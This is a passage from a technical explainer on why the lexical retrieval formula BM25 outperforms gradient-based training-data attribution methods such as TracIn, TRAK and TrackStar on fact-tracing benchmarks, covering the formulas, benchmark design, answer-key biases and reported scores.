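# Why BM25 rivals gradient-based attribution on fact-tracing benchmarks

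## What fact tracing asks, and how BM25 and gradient methods score documents

Fact tracing is the task of finding the training documents from which a language model learned a given fact. A language model is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, often billions of numbers, until it predicts text well. It can be trained on hundreds of millions of documents, so when it completes "Ricky Gervais works as" with "comedian", nobody can simply look up where the answer came from. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) proposed the task and built the first quantitative benchmark for it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They compared methods that use the model's internal workings with BM25, a formula from the 1990s that search engines use to rank documents by the words they share with a query.

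BM25 takes no input from the model, so it would return the same ranking for a model that had never trained on the documents. Yet on the benchmark's real-world facts, it ranked fact-stating documents higher than the model-based methods did. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result with a model of 8 billion parameters. This is puzzling because BM25's main rivals use gradients, which describe how training on one text changes the model's predictions on another, and fact tracing seems to require exactly that information.

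### Support and influence

Part of the difficulty is that "which documents taught the model this fact?" can mean either which documents support the fact, by stating or entailing it, or which documents influenced the prediction. A document influenced the prediction if the model would have given the answer a different probability without it.

One of the queries that Chang and colleagues tried shows how far apart the answers can be. Their model completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa", which is correct. An obituary of Shumye that named the city would support this answer. But the document that their gradient-based method, TrackStar, ranked first among 365 million web passages was a biography of somebody else: Alemayehu G. Mariam, a professor of political science in California. It does not support the answer. It may still have influenced it. Chang and colleagues suggest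 that a model which has not learned about a particular person may guess from statistical associations, for instance between first names and nationalities, and a biography of another Alemayehu could strengthen such an association. (It may also have done nothing of the kind, since TrackStar's ranking is only an estimate of influence.)

A document can also support a fact without having much influence on the model's prediction. If a corpus contains fifty copies of the sentence that states a fact, deleting any one of them would probably leave the prediction unchanged, even though every copy supports the fact.

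It can also be unclear whether a document supports a fact. Akyürek and colleagues point out that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu. The annotations in their real-world dataset mostly cover literal statements and miss indirect ones like this. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) give an example where no single document is enough. A model might name the country with the largest pyramid after learning from one document that the pyramid is in Giza and from another that Giza is in Egypt. They also describe influence through grammar alone. A sentence explaining that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian might help a model call a person from Korea Korean, though it contains no information about Korea.

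The literature has no settled terms for the distinction between support and influence. Chang and colleagues call support "attribution". *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls support "corroborative" attribution and influence "contributive" attribution, and Park and colleagues contrast "fact tracing" with "behavior tracing". Using "fact tracing" this way is awkward because Akyürek and colleagues had defined it causally, as a search for the examples that caused a particular model to make a particular prediction. Their answer key, however, lists the documents that express the fact. To connect the two, they tested on facts that the model got wrong before a round of further training and right afterwards. This makes it plausible, but does not establish, that the model learned each fact from the documents that state it. Much of the later argument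 about BM25 concerns this gap between stating a fact and causing the model's prediction.

### How BM25 scores a document

BM25 treats a document as a bag of words, ignoring their order. It goes through the words of the query, gives the document some credit for each one it contains, and adds up the credits. With the rarity weight that Akyürek and colleagues used, the score of a document $D$ for a query $Q$ is

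$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{t\in Q}\;\log\frac{N+1}{N_t}\;\times\;\frac{(k_1+1)\,f(t,D)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\dfrac{L_D}{L_{\text{avg}}}\right)+f(t,D)}$$

(Their version also adds 1 to the fraction for every query word. As printed, this raises all documents' scores by the same amount and leaves the ranking alone.)

The first factor is the inverse document frequency, which gives rarer words more weight. $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $N_t$ is the number that contain the word $t$. A word that appears in nearly every document gets a weight close to zero, while a surname that appears in ten documents out of a million gets a weight above 11.

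The second factor increases with $f(t,D)$, the number of times the word occurs in the document, but always stays below $k_1+1$. For a document of average length and $k_1=1.5$, the factor is 1 for one occurrence, 1.43 for two, and 2.17 for ten, with a limit of 2.5. With a larger $k_1$, the factor levels off more slowly. The limit prevents a document from ranking first merely by repeating one query word.

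The rest of the formula corrects for document length, where $L_D$ is the document's length and $L_{\text{avg}}$ is the average length in the collection. Long documents contain more words of every kind, so a match in one is weaker evidence that the document is about that word. But some documents are long because they cover more material, and these should not be penalised fully. The parameter $b$ sets how much of the correction applies, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. Common settings are between 1.2 and 2 for $k_1$ and between 0.5 and 0.8 for $b$. Akyürek and colleagues used a public software package's default settings without tuning them.

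An invented example shows which documents BM25 scores highly. Suppose a model completes "Ilse Varnholt was born in" with "Graz". Akyürek and colleagues put both the prompt and the answer in the BM25 query, so the query has six words. Let the collection hold a million documents averaging ten words in length, and set $k_1=1.5$ and $b=0.75$. "Varnholt" occurs in 10 documents (weight 11.5), "Ilse" in 500 (7.6), "Graz" in 1,000 (6.9), "born" in 50,000 (3.0), "was" in 500,000 (0.7) and "in" in 800,000 (0.2). Three of the documents score as follows.

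| Document | Query words present | Sum of rarity weights | Frequency and length factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The botanist Ilse Varnholt came from Graz, where her father kept bees." | Ilse, Varnholt, Graz | 26.0 | 0.92 | 23.9 |
| B. "Ilse Varnholt collected alpine mosses for forty years." | Ilse, Varnholt | 19.1 | 1.10 | 21.0 |
| C. "Pavel Orlik was born in Linz." | was, born, in | 3.9 | 1.22 | 4.8 |

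Document A, which states the fact, ranks first although it has none of the query's phrasing, while Document C ranks last despite repeating that phrasing exactly. The rare name produces this order. If every word had the same weight, C would score 3.7, A 2.8 and B 2.2. With the actual weights, even if C said that Pavel Orlik was born in Graz, and so matched four of the six query words, it would score only 13.2, still below the document about mosses.

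The margin between A and B is much smaller. It comes from the single word "Graz", and A's greater length reduces it. If the sentence about the bees were long enough to bring A to sixteen words, A's score would drop to 20.5 and B would rank first without mentioning a birthplace. A document denying that Ilse Varnholt came from Graz would get the same credit for each matching word as one affirming it. BM25 therefore tests whether a document contains the fact's unusual words, not whether it states the fact, though the two tend to coincide for facts about people and places with unusual names.

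### Influence functions: the effect of a little more weight

Gradient-based attribution starts from the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a query, the loss is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters against the gradient.

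*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions, an older statistical technique, into modern machine learning. An influence function estimates how a model's prediction would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Calculating the exact change would require retraining the model for each example.

Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all $n$ training documents. The gradient of the average loss is then zero at $\hat\theta$. If we give one document $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the minimum shifts by a small amount $\Delta\theta$. At the new minimum, the gradient of the old average loss plus $\epsilon$ times the gradient of the loss on $z$ must equal zero.

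Close to the old minimum, the gradient of the average loss is roughly $H\,\Delta\theta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Putting this into the balance condition gives $H\,\Delta\theta+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0$, and therefore

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

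That is the change in the model. The change in the loss on a query $q$ follows from the chain rule, by taking the dot product of the query's gradient with the change in the parameters (multiply matching entries, then add). Per unit of extra weight, this is

$$\mathcal I(z,q)=-\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

A negative value means that more weight on the document would lower the query's loss, so the document helped. Flipping the sign and sorting from largest to smallest ranks the most helpful documents first. Deleting the document corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$ and adding a second copy to $\epsilon=+1/n$, so the same value can be used to estimate the effect of either change.

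The inverse Hessian can reverse a ranking. In a model with two parameters, a query might have the gradient (2, 1), one document (3, 0) and another (0, 2). The documents' dot products with the query are 6 and 2, so the first ranks higher. But the average loss might curve ten times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, because many other documents depend on the first parameter's current value. Dividing by the curvature would then change the scores to 0.6 and 2 and rank the second document first. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. In a small model that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens, leaving out the Hessian made every training image of a seven look helpful for recognising a given seven. With the Hessian included, many of those images turned out to be harmful.

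The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. For a simple classifier, Koh and Liang checked the estimates against models retrained without the document, and the two matched closely. Large language models satisfy neither assumption. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain that the formula then estimates how the finished model would respond if one lowered the loss on the document while penalising any drift from the model's current parameters and outputs. Because this is a small local adjustment, they expect it to miss larger reorganisations during training. The Hessian is also very large, with about $6\times10^{19}$ entries for 8 billion parameters, so every practical method approximates it.

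### TracIn: credit for steps taken during training

Akyürek and colleagues judged that influence functions required too much computation for fact tracing, so they turned to TracIn, which doesn't need the Hessian. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines influence by how the loss on the query changes during training. Each training step on a document changes this loss slightly, and the document's ideal influence is the total drop in the loss over all the steps that used it. If each step uses one document, the influences of all the documents add up exactly to the drop in the query's loss from the start of training to the end.

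Measuring every one of those drops directly would mean knowing the query in advance and checking it after each step. A first-order approximation avoids this. In plain gradient descent, one step on document $z$ changes the parameters from $\theta_t$ to

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size. For a small step, the change in the query's loss is roughly the query's gradient times the change in the parameters, so

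$$L(q,\theta_t)-L(q,\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that improves the model on the document also improves it on the query. For example, with a step size of 0.001 and a dot product of 10, the query's loss falls by about 0.01, which raises an answer's probability from 10% to about 10.1%. In a small network for recognising digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes in loss.

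Nobody stores the parameters at every step of a long training run, but developers do commonly save them at intervals, as checkpoints. The practical version of TracIn therefore computes the dot product at a handful of checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ and sums:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(q,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_i).$$

Garima and colleagues call documents with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. The checkpoint formula assumes that the model trains on each document once between checkpoints, and it uses the parameters saved afterwards instead of those the model had when it trained on the document. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that this may make the estimates less accurate. Akyürek and colleagues used three checkpoints and adjusted the gradients for scale, an adjustment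 that matters a good deal.

TracIn and influence functions both compare the gradient of a document with the gradient of a query, but they treat duplicates differently. Influence functions are meant to estimate the effect of deleting a document. If a fact appears in ten identical sentences, deleting one changes little, so the effect is close to zero for each. TracIn can credit every copy for the steps in which it lowered the loss. Garima and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and it seems to be one for facts that recur across a corpus. However, a large TracIn score does not imply that the model would have failed without the document, because the model might have learned the fact from another copy.

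### Why a gradient score can pass over the document that states the fact

A document's gradient sums contributions from every word the model had to predict in it, whereas the query's gradient usually covers only the answer. Their dot product is large whenever learning to predict the document would help the model predict the answer, for whatever reason. Neither gradient formula has a term for what the document asserts.

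For the invented query about Ilse Varnholt, a sentence stating that Pavel Orlik was born in Graz could easily get a high score. Training on it makes "Graz" more probable after "was born in", which is part of what the query requires. Document A, which states the fact, also trains the model to produce "Graz", but after different words. Either document could have the larger dot product, depending on the state of the model, and either ranking could accurately describe influence. Document A could even score near zero if the model already predicted all of it confidently, because the model would have little left to learn from it.

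Akyürek and colleagues give a few retrieval examples that show the contrast. For the query "Kenneth Leighton plays", with the answer "piano", BM25's top three documents were versions of one sentence about the composer Kenneth Leighton writing a prize-winning fantasia for piano, each with a different word blanked out. TracIn returned a sentence about a former pupil of Leighton Park School, one about a priest called Kenneth Augustine Bray, and one about the Leighton Road Evangelical Church. BM25 adds the weights of "Kenneth" and "Leighton", so a document with both names easily outscores a document with one. TracIn's results evidently reflect the names too, but it has no comparable rule for ranking documents with both names higher.

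A few printed examples cannot show how often this happens. This example is also flawed, because the answer key counts the sentence about the fantasia as stating that Leighton plays the piano, when strictly it states only that he composed for the instrument.

### From rankings to scores

Benchmarks summarize thousands of such rankings in a few numbers, two of which are standard. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the first correct document for each query. If that document is at rank $r$, the query scores $1/r$, and MRR is the average score over all queries. For example, if a method ranks the first correct document 1st for one query, 4th for a second and 10th for a third, its MRR is $(1+0.25+0.1)/3=0.45$. (Some papers multiply by 100 and would report 45.) Moving the first correct document from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.5 to a query's score, while moving it from rank 100 to rank 10 adds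 only 0.09, so MRR mostly reflects the top of the list.

Recall@k is usually the share of a query's correct documents that appear among the top $k$. If the answer key lists five documents and three of them are in the top ten, Recall@10 is 0.6. If the key lists forty, even a perfect method can score only 0.25. Chang and colleagues use the same name for a more lenient measure, the proportion of facts with at least one supporting document in the top ten. By their definition, three hits out of five and one hit out of forty both count as full successes, so recall figures from different papers may not be comparable.

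Both measures also depend on the candidate set, the documents that a method has to rank. Adding candidates can never improve a correct document's rank, and a document ranked first among 300 candidates may rank 5,000th among 20 million. Most important for explaining BM25's scores, both measures count a document as correct only if the answer key lists it as stating the fact. A method that ranked documents perfectly by influence would lose points wherever the influential documents were not on that list.

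### Candidate explanations

That observation suggests the first explanation for BM25's lead, which is that the benchmarks score methods on finding documents that support a fact, while gradient methods estimate which documents influenced the model. A gradient method may therefore estimate influence correctly and still score low. Park and colleagues explain their own method's low score this way.

BM25 may also do well because it counts matching words, and benchmark queries name the same people and places as the documents in the answer key, often in identical form. Akyürek and colleagues raise this possibility about their own dataset, and Chang and colleagues call the task "highly lexical".

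The third explanation is that gradient scores are noisy and miss fact-stating documents that influenced the model. Long or repetitive documents can accumulate large gradients that match many queries weakly. A text's gradient also vanishes once the model predicts the text confidently, an effect called saturation, which can hide the documents from which the model learned a fact early in training. The influence may also be spread over so many documents that none stands out. Errors in the answer keys could add to any of these problems.

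These explanations are compatible, but they predict different results. If BM25 benefits from shared wording, its lead should shrink when the documents express the same facts in other words. If gradient scores are noisy, reducing the noise should improve the gradient methods' results against the same answer key. If the targets differ, removing the documents that a gradient method ranks highest should harm the model's answers more than removing BM25's top-ranked documents.

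## Scores on benchmarks with annotated facts

The evidence for BM25's lead in fact tracing comes from a handful of benchmarks with answer keys. Akyürek and colleagues created the first, FTRACE-TREx. Later researchers reused its facts, queries or scoring, so its design affects most of the scores below.

### How FTRACE-TREx works

The training documents come from T-REx, a corpus of short encyclopedia abstracts in which every sentence is annotated with the facts it expresses. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Kenneth Leighton, plays, piano), and the annotations also mark where the subject and object appear in the sentence.

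Akyürek and colleagues made each training example by blanking out the subject or object of one fact in a sentence, and the model had to fill in the blank. A single sentence therefore produced several examples, which is why BM25's top three results for the query about Kenneth Leighton were all versions of one sentence. About 448,000 sentences produced 1.56 million examples.

The queries come from LAMA, an earlier test of what language models know, which covers the same triples. LAMA has a template sentence for each relation, so the query about Leighton is "Kenneth Leighton plays ___" and the answer is "piano". A T-REx sentence is correct for a query if its annotations include the query's triple. A query has 83 correct examples on average, counting each blanked version of a sentence separately.

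Each sentence gets the highest score among its blanked versions, because the aim is to find the right sentence rather than a particular blank. The choice of blank affects a gradient method's scores because the loss covers only the missing words. It has almost no effect on BM25 scores, since BM25's bag of words also includes the missing words.

The model was mT5-base, a multilingual model with 580 million parameters. Its original training data included all of Wikipedia, so it had already been trained on many of the facts. Before any further training, the right answer was among its top three guesses for 24.3% of the queries. Fine-tuning it on the T-REx examples raised its accuracy to 47.4%.

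A method cannot trace a fact to the T-REx sentences if the model had learned the fact before it was trained on them. The main results therefore cover only queries that the model learned during fine-tuning, meaning that the right answer was outside its top three predictions beforehand and was its first prediction afterwards. This filter is imperfect because, as Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge, the model may already have been close to predicting the right answer, and a small change from fine-tuning would then have been enough to alter its prediction.

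### Why the candidate set favours gradient methods

Gradient scores were too expensive to compute for the whole collection. Scoring a few hundred candidates for one query took about 15 minutes, and at that rate ranking all 1.56 million examples would have taken about six weeks per query. Akyürek and colleagues instead gave each method a small candidate set made up of:

- all the correct examples for the query
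- BM25's 100 highest-ranked examples
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
- 100 other random examples

It might look as if this set favours BM25, since BM25 helped to choose it. In fact it does the opposite. BM25's top 100 contains the wrong sentences that BM25 finds most convincing, so BM25 faces the same competition here as it would in the full collection and gets the same rank. (The exception is a query for which BM25 ranks no correct sentence in its top 100. The small set then leaves out some of the wrong sentences ahead of the first correct one, but such a query adds at most about 0.01 to BM25's score in the full collection.)

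The 1.56 million examples may include hundreds of wrong ones that TracIn would rank above the correct sentence, but most of these are not in the candidate set, so the evaluation doesn't test gradient methods against them. The same-answer examples partly make up for this. Akyürek and colleagues included them because they had noticed that gradient and embedding methods tend to return examples with the query's answer. But those 100 are a random sample, not the 100 that TracIn would have ranked highest.

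A correct sentence can't rank lower when there are fewer candidates, so a gradient method's MRR on this smaller set is an upper limit on its MRR over the full collection. BM25's MRR is practically the same on both. If BM25 beats a gradient method on the smaller set, it would therefore beat it on the full collection too.

### BM25's lead on FTRACE-TREx

BM25 beat TracIn. Averaged over three random samples of 200 queries, BM25's MRR was 0.776 (77.6 on the paper's 100-point scale), and the best version of TracIn scored 0.624. Akyürek and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations (embeddings) of the query and the sentence, which scored 0.643 at best. Adding the TracIn and embedding scores together gave 0.677, the best result of any method that used the model. Returning random sentences with the right answer scored 0.145.

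Careless tuning of the gradient-based methods does not explain the gap, because Akyürek and colleagues searched over layers, checkpoints and ways of scaling the gradients, and reported the best combination they found. They ran BM25 on its default settings.

The methods are much closer on Recall@10. BM25 found 60.9% of the correct sentences in its top ten, TracIn 57.5%, and the combination of TracIn and embeddings 61.7%, about level with BM25. BM25's advantage on this benchmark therefore comes mainly from ranking a correct sentence at or near the top of the list, rather than from finding more of them. The combination's 61.7% is again an upper limit, though, and it might fall well below BM25 if it had to rank the full collection.

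An appendix to the paper breaks the MRR down by parts of the fact, and this suggests where TracIn goes wrong. With gradients from the fine-tuned model, TracIn's MRR was 0.995 for matching the subject and 0.887 for matching the object, both higher than BM25's 0.883 and 0.857. For the whole fact, it was only 0.486. So TracIn nearly always put a sentence about one of the two entities at the top, but often not a sentence that connected them. (The subject figure is less impressive than it looks, since random sentences with the right answer scored 0.981 on it.)

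TracIn's best score, 0.624, comes from checkpoints that the developers saved during the model's original training, before fine-tuning began. Checkpoints from the fine-tuning run, in which the model learned these facts, gave only 0.486. Akyürek and colleagues call this surprising. The original training data included Wikipedia, so the earlier gradients may carry some trace of the same text. Even so, this result and BM25's high score, which it gets without using any model, make it hard to read a high MRR as evidence that a method has found the cause of a prediction.

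### Later tests with newer methods and models

Park and colleagues ran the same benchmark in 2023 with a smaller model, mT5-small (300 million parameters). Their method, TRAK, compresses gradients with a random projection and then corrects them for curvature. TRAK scored an MRR of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25.

TRAK clearly beat the version of TracIn that Park and colleagues ran, but that version was far weaker than the one in the original study. They warn that the two studies' scores are not comparable because the models differ. The settings probably matter too, because the original TracIn was heavily tuned. TRAK's 0.42 is below even the lower of the two original TracIn scores, so this test does not show that TRAK is better at finding documents that state a fact.

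Chang and colleagues dropped the small candidate set. They trained their 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and wrote a prompt template for each of 97 relations, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They sampled 5,415 facts from a set of 1.2 million. To balance rare and common facts, they sorted the facts into six bands by the number of C4 passages mentioning both entities, from fewer than ten to several hundred thousand, and took up to 1,000 from each band.

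In the first test, each method ranked all 19.6 million sentences in T-REx. On average, only 2.5 sentences supported each fact. BM25's MRR was 0.592 and TrackStar's was 0.365. BM25 put at least one supporting sentence in its top ten for 77.3% of the facts, compared with 49.6% for TrackStar.

This first test is not quite fact tracing, because the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on C4 and not on the T-REx sentences, although C4 comes from the web and may contain some of the same text. The second test fixes this by having each method rank all 365 million passages in C4, the model's entire training set. BM25 scored 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338. BM25 placed a supporting passage in the top ten for 84.5% of facts. TrackStar did so for 51.5%, which is still remarkable for a gradient method searching that many passages.

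Two further checks suggest the result is robust. Chang and colleagues repeated the T-REx test with two other sets of prompts, one of which moved the subject away from the start ("The birthplace of ... is"). BM25's MRR stayed between 0.592 and 0.617, while TrackStar's fell to 0.331 and 0.299. They also split the facts by whether the model got them right. TrackStar scored 0.358 on facts the model got right and 0.379 on those it got wrong, and BM25 scored about 0.59 on both, so the model's failure to learn some facts doesn't seem to explain why gradient methods scored badly.

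The gap may narrow as models improve. TrackStar's MRR rose as the model grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and also rose during training. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on passages that state a fact. Even with their largest model, though, TrackStar scored well below BM25.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reran a reduced version of FTRACE with three newer models (Pythia-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B). This version had 285 queries and 6,708 training examples, 5,000 of them irrelevant facts. Because the models predict text from left to right, the paper reworded each query as an instruction to fill in the blank. It tested five gradient methods, including LESS, which rescales gradients using the optimiser's records, and a simple cosine similarity between gradients. None came close to BM25, as the lower rows of this table show.

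| Test | Model | Documents to rank | BM25 MRR | Best gradient MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | mT5-base | Correct examples and up to 300 others | 0.776 | 0.624 (TracIn) |
| Park and colleagues | mT5-small | Correct examples and 300 others | 0.77 | 0.42 (TRAK) |
| Chang and colleagues, T-REx | 8B model | 19.6 million | 0.592 | 0.365 (TrackStar) |
| Chang and colleagues, C4 | 8B model | 365 million | 0.687 | 0.338 (TrackStar) |
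| Jiao and colleagues | Pythia-1B | 6,708 | 0.680 | 0.350 (gradient cosine) |
| Jiao and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 6,708 | 0.797 | 0.317 (LESS) |
| Jiao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 6,708 | 0.850 | 0.465 (gradient cosine) |

BM25's score in the last three rows changes with the model, even though its formula doesn't use the model. This is probably because Jiao and colleagues selected queries by how consistently each model answered them, so the three models were tested on different queries. The rise in the best gradient score from the 1-billion-parameter models to the 8-billion-parameter one is therefore weak evidence that gradient methods improve with scale, since the larger model's queries may have been easier to trace. BM25's score also rose, which suggests that they were. The plain gradient dot product's score fell from 0.111 with Pythia-1B to 0.010 with Llama-3.1-8B.

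Jiao and colleagues attribute BM25's lead to the benchmark, arguing that the training examples that state a fact often resemble the query so closely in wording and meaning that even a simple method can find them. They then built a dataset with altered facts, on which gradient methods outperform BM25.

### What a larger candidate set does

The table does not show how sharply a score from a small candidate set can fall when the set grows. Chang and colleagues first ran TRAK in the original setting, with about 300 wrong candidates per query, and got an MRR of 0.401, close to the 0.42 that its developers had reported. When TRAK ranked all 19.6 million sentences, its MRR was 0.001, and it put a supporting sentence in the top ten for roughly five of the 5,415 facts.

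Suppose a method ranks the correct sentence above 99% of wrong ones. Among 300 wrong candidates, about three will rank higher, which puts the correct sentence in fourth place with a reciprocal rank of 0.25. Among 19.6 million, about 196,000 will rank higher, and the reciprocal rank falls to about 0.000005. To keep the correct sentence in fourth place, the method would have to rank it above all but three of the 19.6 million. A test with 300 candidates can barely distinguish a method that could do this from one that ranks it above only 99% of wrong ones.

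Not every gradient method does this badly: TrackStar scored 0.365 against the same 19.6 million sentences. TRAK has particular weaknesses, mainly in how it weights words and scales gradients. Still, TRAK's result shows that the upper limits from FTRACE-TREx can be very loose. From TracIn's best score of 0.624, we can infer that it would do worse than BM25 on the full collection, but not by how much.

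BM25's score also falls when the collection grows, though far less. It scored 0.776 on FTRACE-TREx, in effect ranking all 448,000 sentences. It scored 0.592 with over 40 times as many sentences to rank, of which only 2.5 were correct on average. The names in a query are often rare enough to exclude nearly all other sentences, even in a larger collection.

BM25 scored higher on C4 than on T-REx, even though C4 has almost 19 times as many documents, so size is not the only thing that makes a candidate set hard. This is probably because C4 repeats many of these facts in long passages, so there are more correct documents to find. MRR depends only on how high the first correct document ranks.

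### Which documents the answer keys list

The answer keys behind these scores favor BM25. In T-REx, a sentence supports a fact if the annotations locate the subject and object in it and link them by the relation. The BM25 query contains the subject and the answer (the object), so a correct sentence normally contains the query's two most distinctive terms, unless it uses a different name for one of them. The words for the relation can vary, but they usually carry little weight in the BM25 score.

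Chang and colleagues slightly strengthened this link between the key and the wording. T-REx annotates abstracts, but they needed to know which sentence stated the fact. They began with the sentences in which the annotations marked the subject, the relation and the object. Because the annotations had missed many mentions, they also used string matching on each abstract that stated the fact, and accepted every sentence that contained some form of both the subject's and the object's names. They write that this step "slightly biases" the labels towards lexical matches, but that leaving it out would have missed many correct sentences.

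They also excluded mentions that consisted only of a common word such as "she". Suppose an abstract introduces Ilse Varnholt, the invented botanist from the BM25 example, and continues "She was born in Graz." The second sentence would not count as support, because it doesn't identify her when read alone. The rule is reasonable for judging sentences one at a time, but it removes from the answer key the kind of sentence that BM25 would be likely to miss. BM25 is therefore not penalized for missing it, and a gradient method that ranked it first would get no credit.

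Chang and colleagues do not report scores without the string-matching step, so its effect on BM25's lead is unknown. Their C4 test gives an indirect check because it used a different kind of answer key. Nobody had annotated C4's 365 million passages, so they used a second language model, with 11 billion parameters, to judge whether each retrieved passage entailed the fact. They scored each passage in overlapping windows of three sentences and counted it as support if any window scored at least 0.5. This method did not require a matching name, and a three-sentence window could include enough context to show who "she" refers to. BM25's lead over TrackStar was larger on C4 (0.349) than on T-REx (0.227), so string matching in the labels cannot be the main reason for the lead.

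The judge also makes mistakes. Chang and colleagues checked 100 passages it had accepted and 100 it had rejected, without knowing which were which, and found a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%. Just over half of the errors were borderline cases in which a passage implied the fact without strictly entailing it. These error rates make the exact scores uncertain, since each fact has ten passages and correcting a few wrong rejections could turn many failures into successes. But the errors would have to be spread very unevenly between the methods to reverse their ranking, and many of the TrackStar passages that the judge rejected are far from borderline. The judge may also be more likely to accept passages that repeat the query's wording, which would favour BM25, but the error rates do not show whether this happens.

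The borderline cases matter because a model could often plausibly have learned from them. One query asked for the native language of the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema. According to TrackStar's top passage, he was born in Amsterdam and his ancestors came from the Netherlands. This is good evidence for the answer "Dutch", but the passage counted as a failure because it never mentions a language.

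The T-REx annotations are supposed to cover literal statements, but they don't do so consistently. One FTRACE-TREx query is about who the presenter Mishal Husain works for, and the answer is the BBC. All three types of method ranked the same sentence first. It says that the BBC broadcast a series of the programme *Star Spell*, in which Husain took over as word pronouncer, and the key lists it as correct. The sentence suggests that Husain worked for the BBC, but no more directly than a birth in Amsterdam suggests that somebody speaks Dutch. The difference is that the sentence about Husain contains both her name and the BBC's.

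Some labels are wrong or incomplete. T-REx's annotations are partly automatic, and Akyürek and colleagues list labelling errors as a limitation of their benchmark. Some facts also have more than one right answer. The answer key lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian, so the model's answer of "actor" counted as an error. For one query, about which country "City" is in, the expected answer is "Finland". Chang and colleagues removed facts with several listed answers and nine vague relation types, but cases like these remained.

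Random annotation errors would lower every method's score and could not give BM25 a lead. They may even hurt BM25 more than other methods. If the annotators missed a sentence that states the fact in plain words, BM25 will probably rank it near the top and be marked wrong. Errors help BM25 only if they depend on wording, such as when the annotations omit paraphrases or count any sentence with both names as stating the fact.

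Incomplete answer keys don't account for all of the gradient methods' failures either. Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's top ten C4 passages by how they related to the query. For facts with 100 to 1,000 mentions in C4, close to 40% of the passages entailed the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. A partial match might well have influenced the model. For example, the top passage for "Disneyland is named after" was about Gerlaw City, named after Robert Gerlaw, and could have taught the model how to phrase such sentences. But for a query about the city where Cadillac was formed, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia, which has no apparent bearing on the answer "Detroit". Chang and colleagues describe such passages as noise and say that entirely irrelevant ones are fairly rare.

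### Text embeddings also beat gradients

If BM25 led only because it counts matching words, a method that compares meanings should not share its advantage. Chang and colleagues tested such a method, Gecko, a separate neural network trained to turn texts into lists of 768 numbers so that texts about the same thing get similar lists. Like BM25, Gecko takes no input from the model under study, but it can match a sentence to a query when they have few words in common.

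Gecko did about as well as BM25. On the 19.6 million T-REx sentences, its MRR was 0.620, compared with 0.592 for BM25. On C4, it scored 0.636, compared with BM25's 0.687. Both were far ahead of TrackStar on both collections, so a method doesn't need exact word overlap to beat gradient methods on these benchmarks. Gecko and BM25 both look for text about the same thing as the query, regardless of how that text affected the model. Their lead over TrackStar is what one would expect if the benchmarks reward finding support and gradient methods estimate influence.

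Gecko's results don't rule out wording as a partial explanation, however. A text embedding also reflects the names in a text, and the correct documents nearly always contain the query's names. Akyürek and colleagues got the best results from embeddings in their model's first layer, which represents individual words before the model combines them. They concluded that the embeddings succeeded largely by capturing lexical similarity. Jiao and colleagues also compared texts by their models' internal representations. This beat every gradient method with the two Llama models (an MRR of 0.547 against 0.317, and 0.500 against 0.465) but not with Pythia-1B (0.231 against 0.350), and it always trailed BM25. Embeddings are therefore not reliably better than gradients. Gecko may do so much better because its developers trained it specifically for comparing texts.

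These benchmarks differ in too many ways to show how much each explanation contributes. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the field as a whole. BM25 beats gradient methods on the benchmarks of Akyürek and colleagues and Chang and colleagues, but loses on the altered facts of Jiao and colleagues. The training data, queries and task all change from one benchmark to the next, so nobody can tell which change reversed the result. Finding out requires datasets in which only the wording changes.

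## Controlled datasets that change wording, repetition and distractors

The simplest way for researchers to change a fact's wording without changing anything else is to invent the fact. A model can't have learned an invented fact before the experiment, and the researchers know which documents state it because they wrote them. They can then reword the documents, repeat them or add misleading ones, and see which methods' rankings get worse.

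### Entities with four names

Akyürek and colleagues suspected that real facts put gradient methods at a disadvantage, because the model may already know those facts and because of shared wording. So they built a second dataset, FTRACE-Synth, from invented facts.

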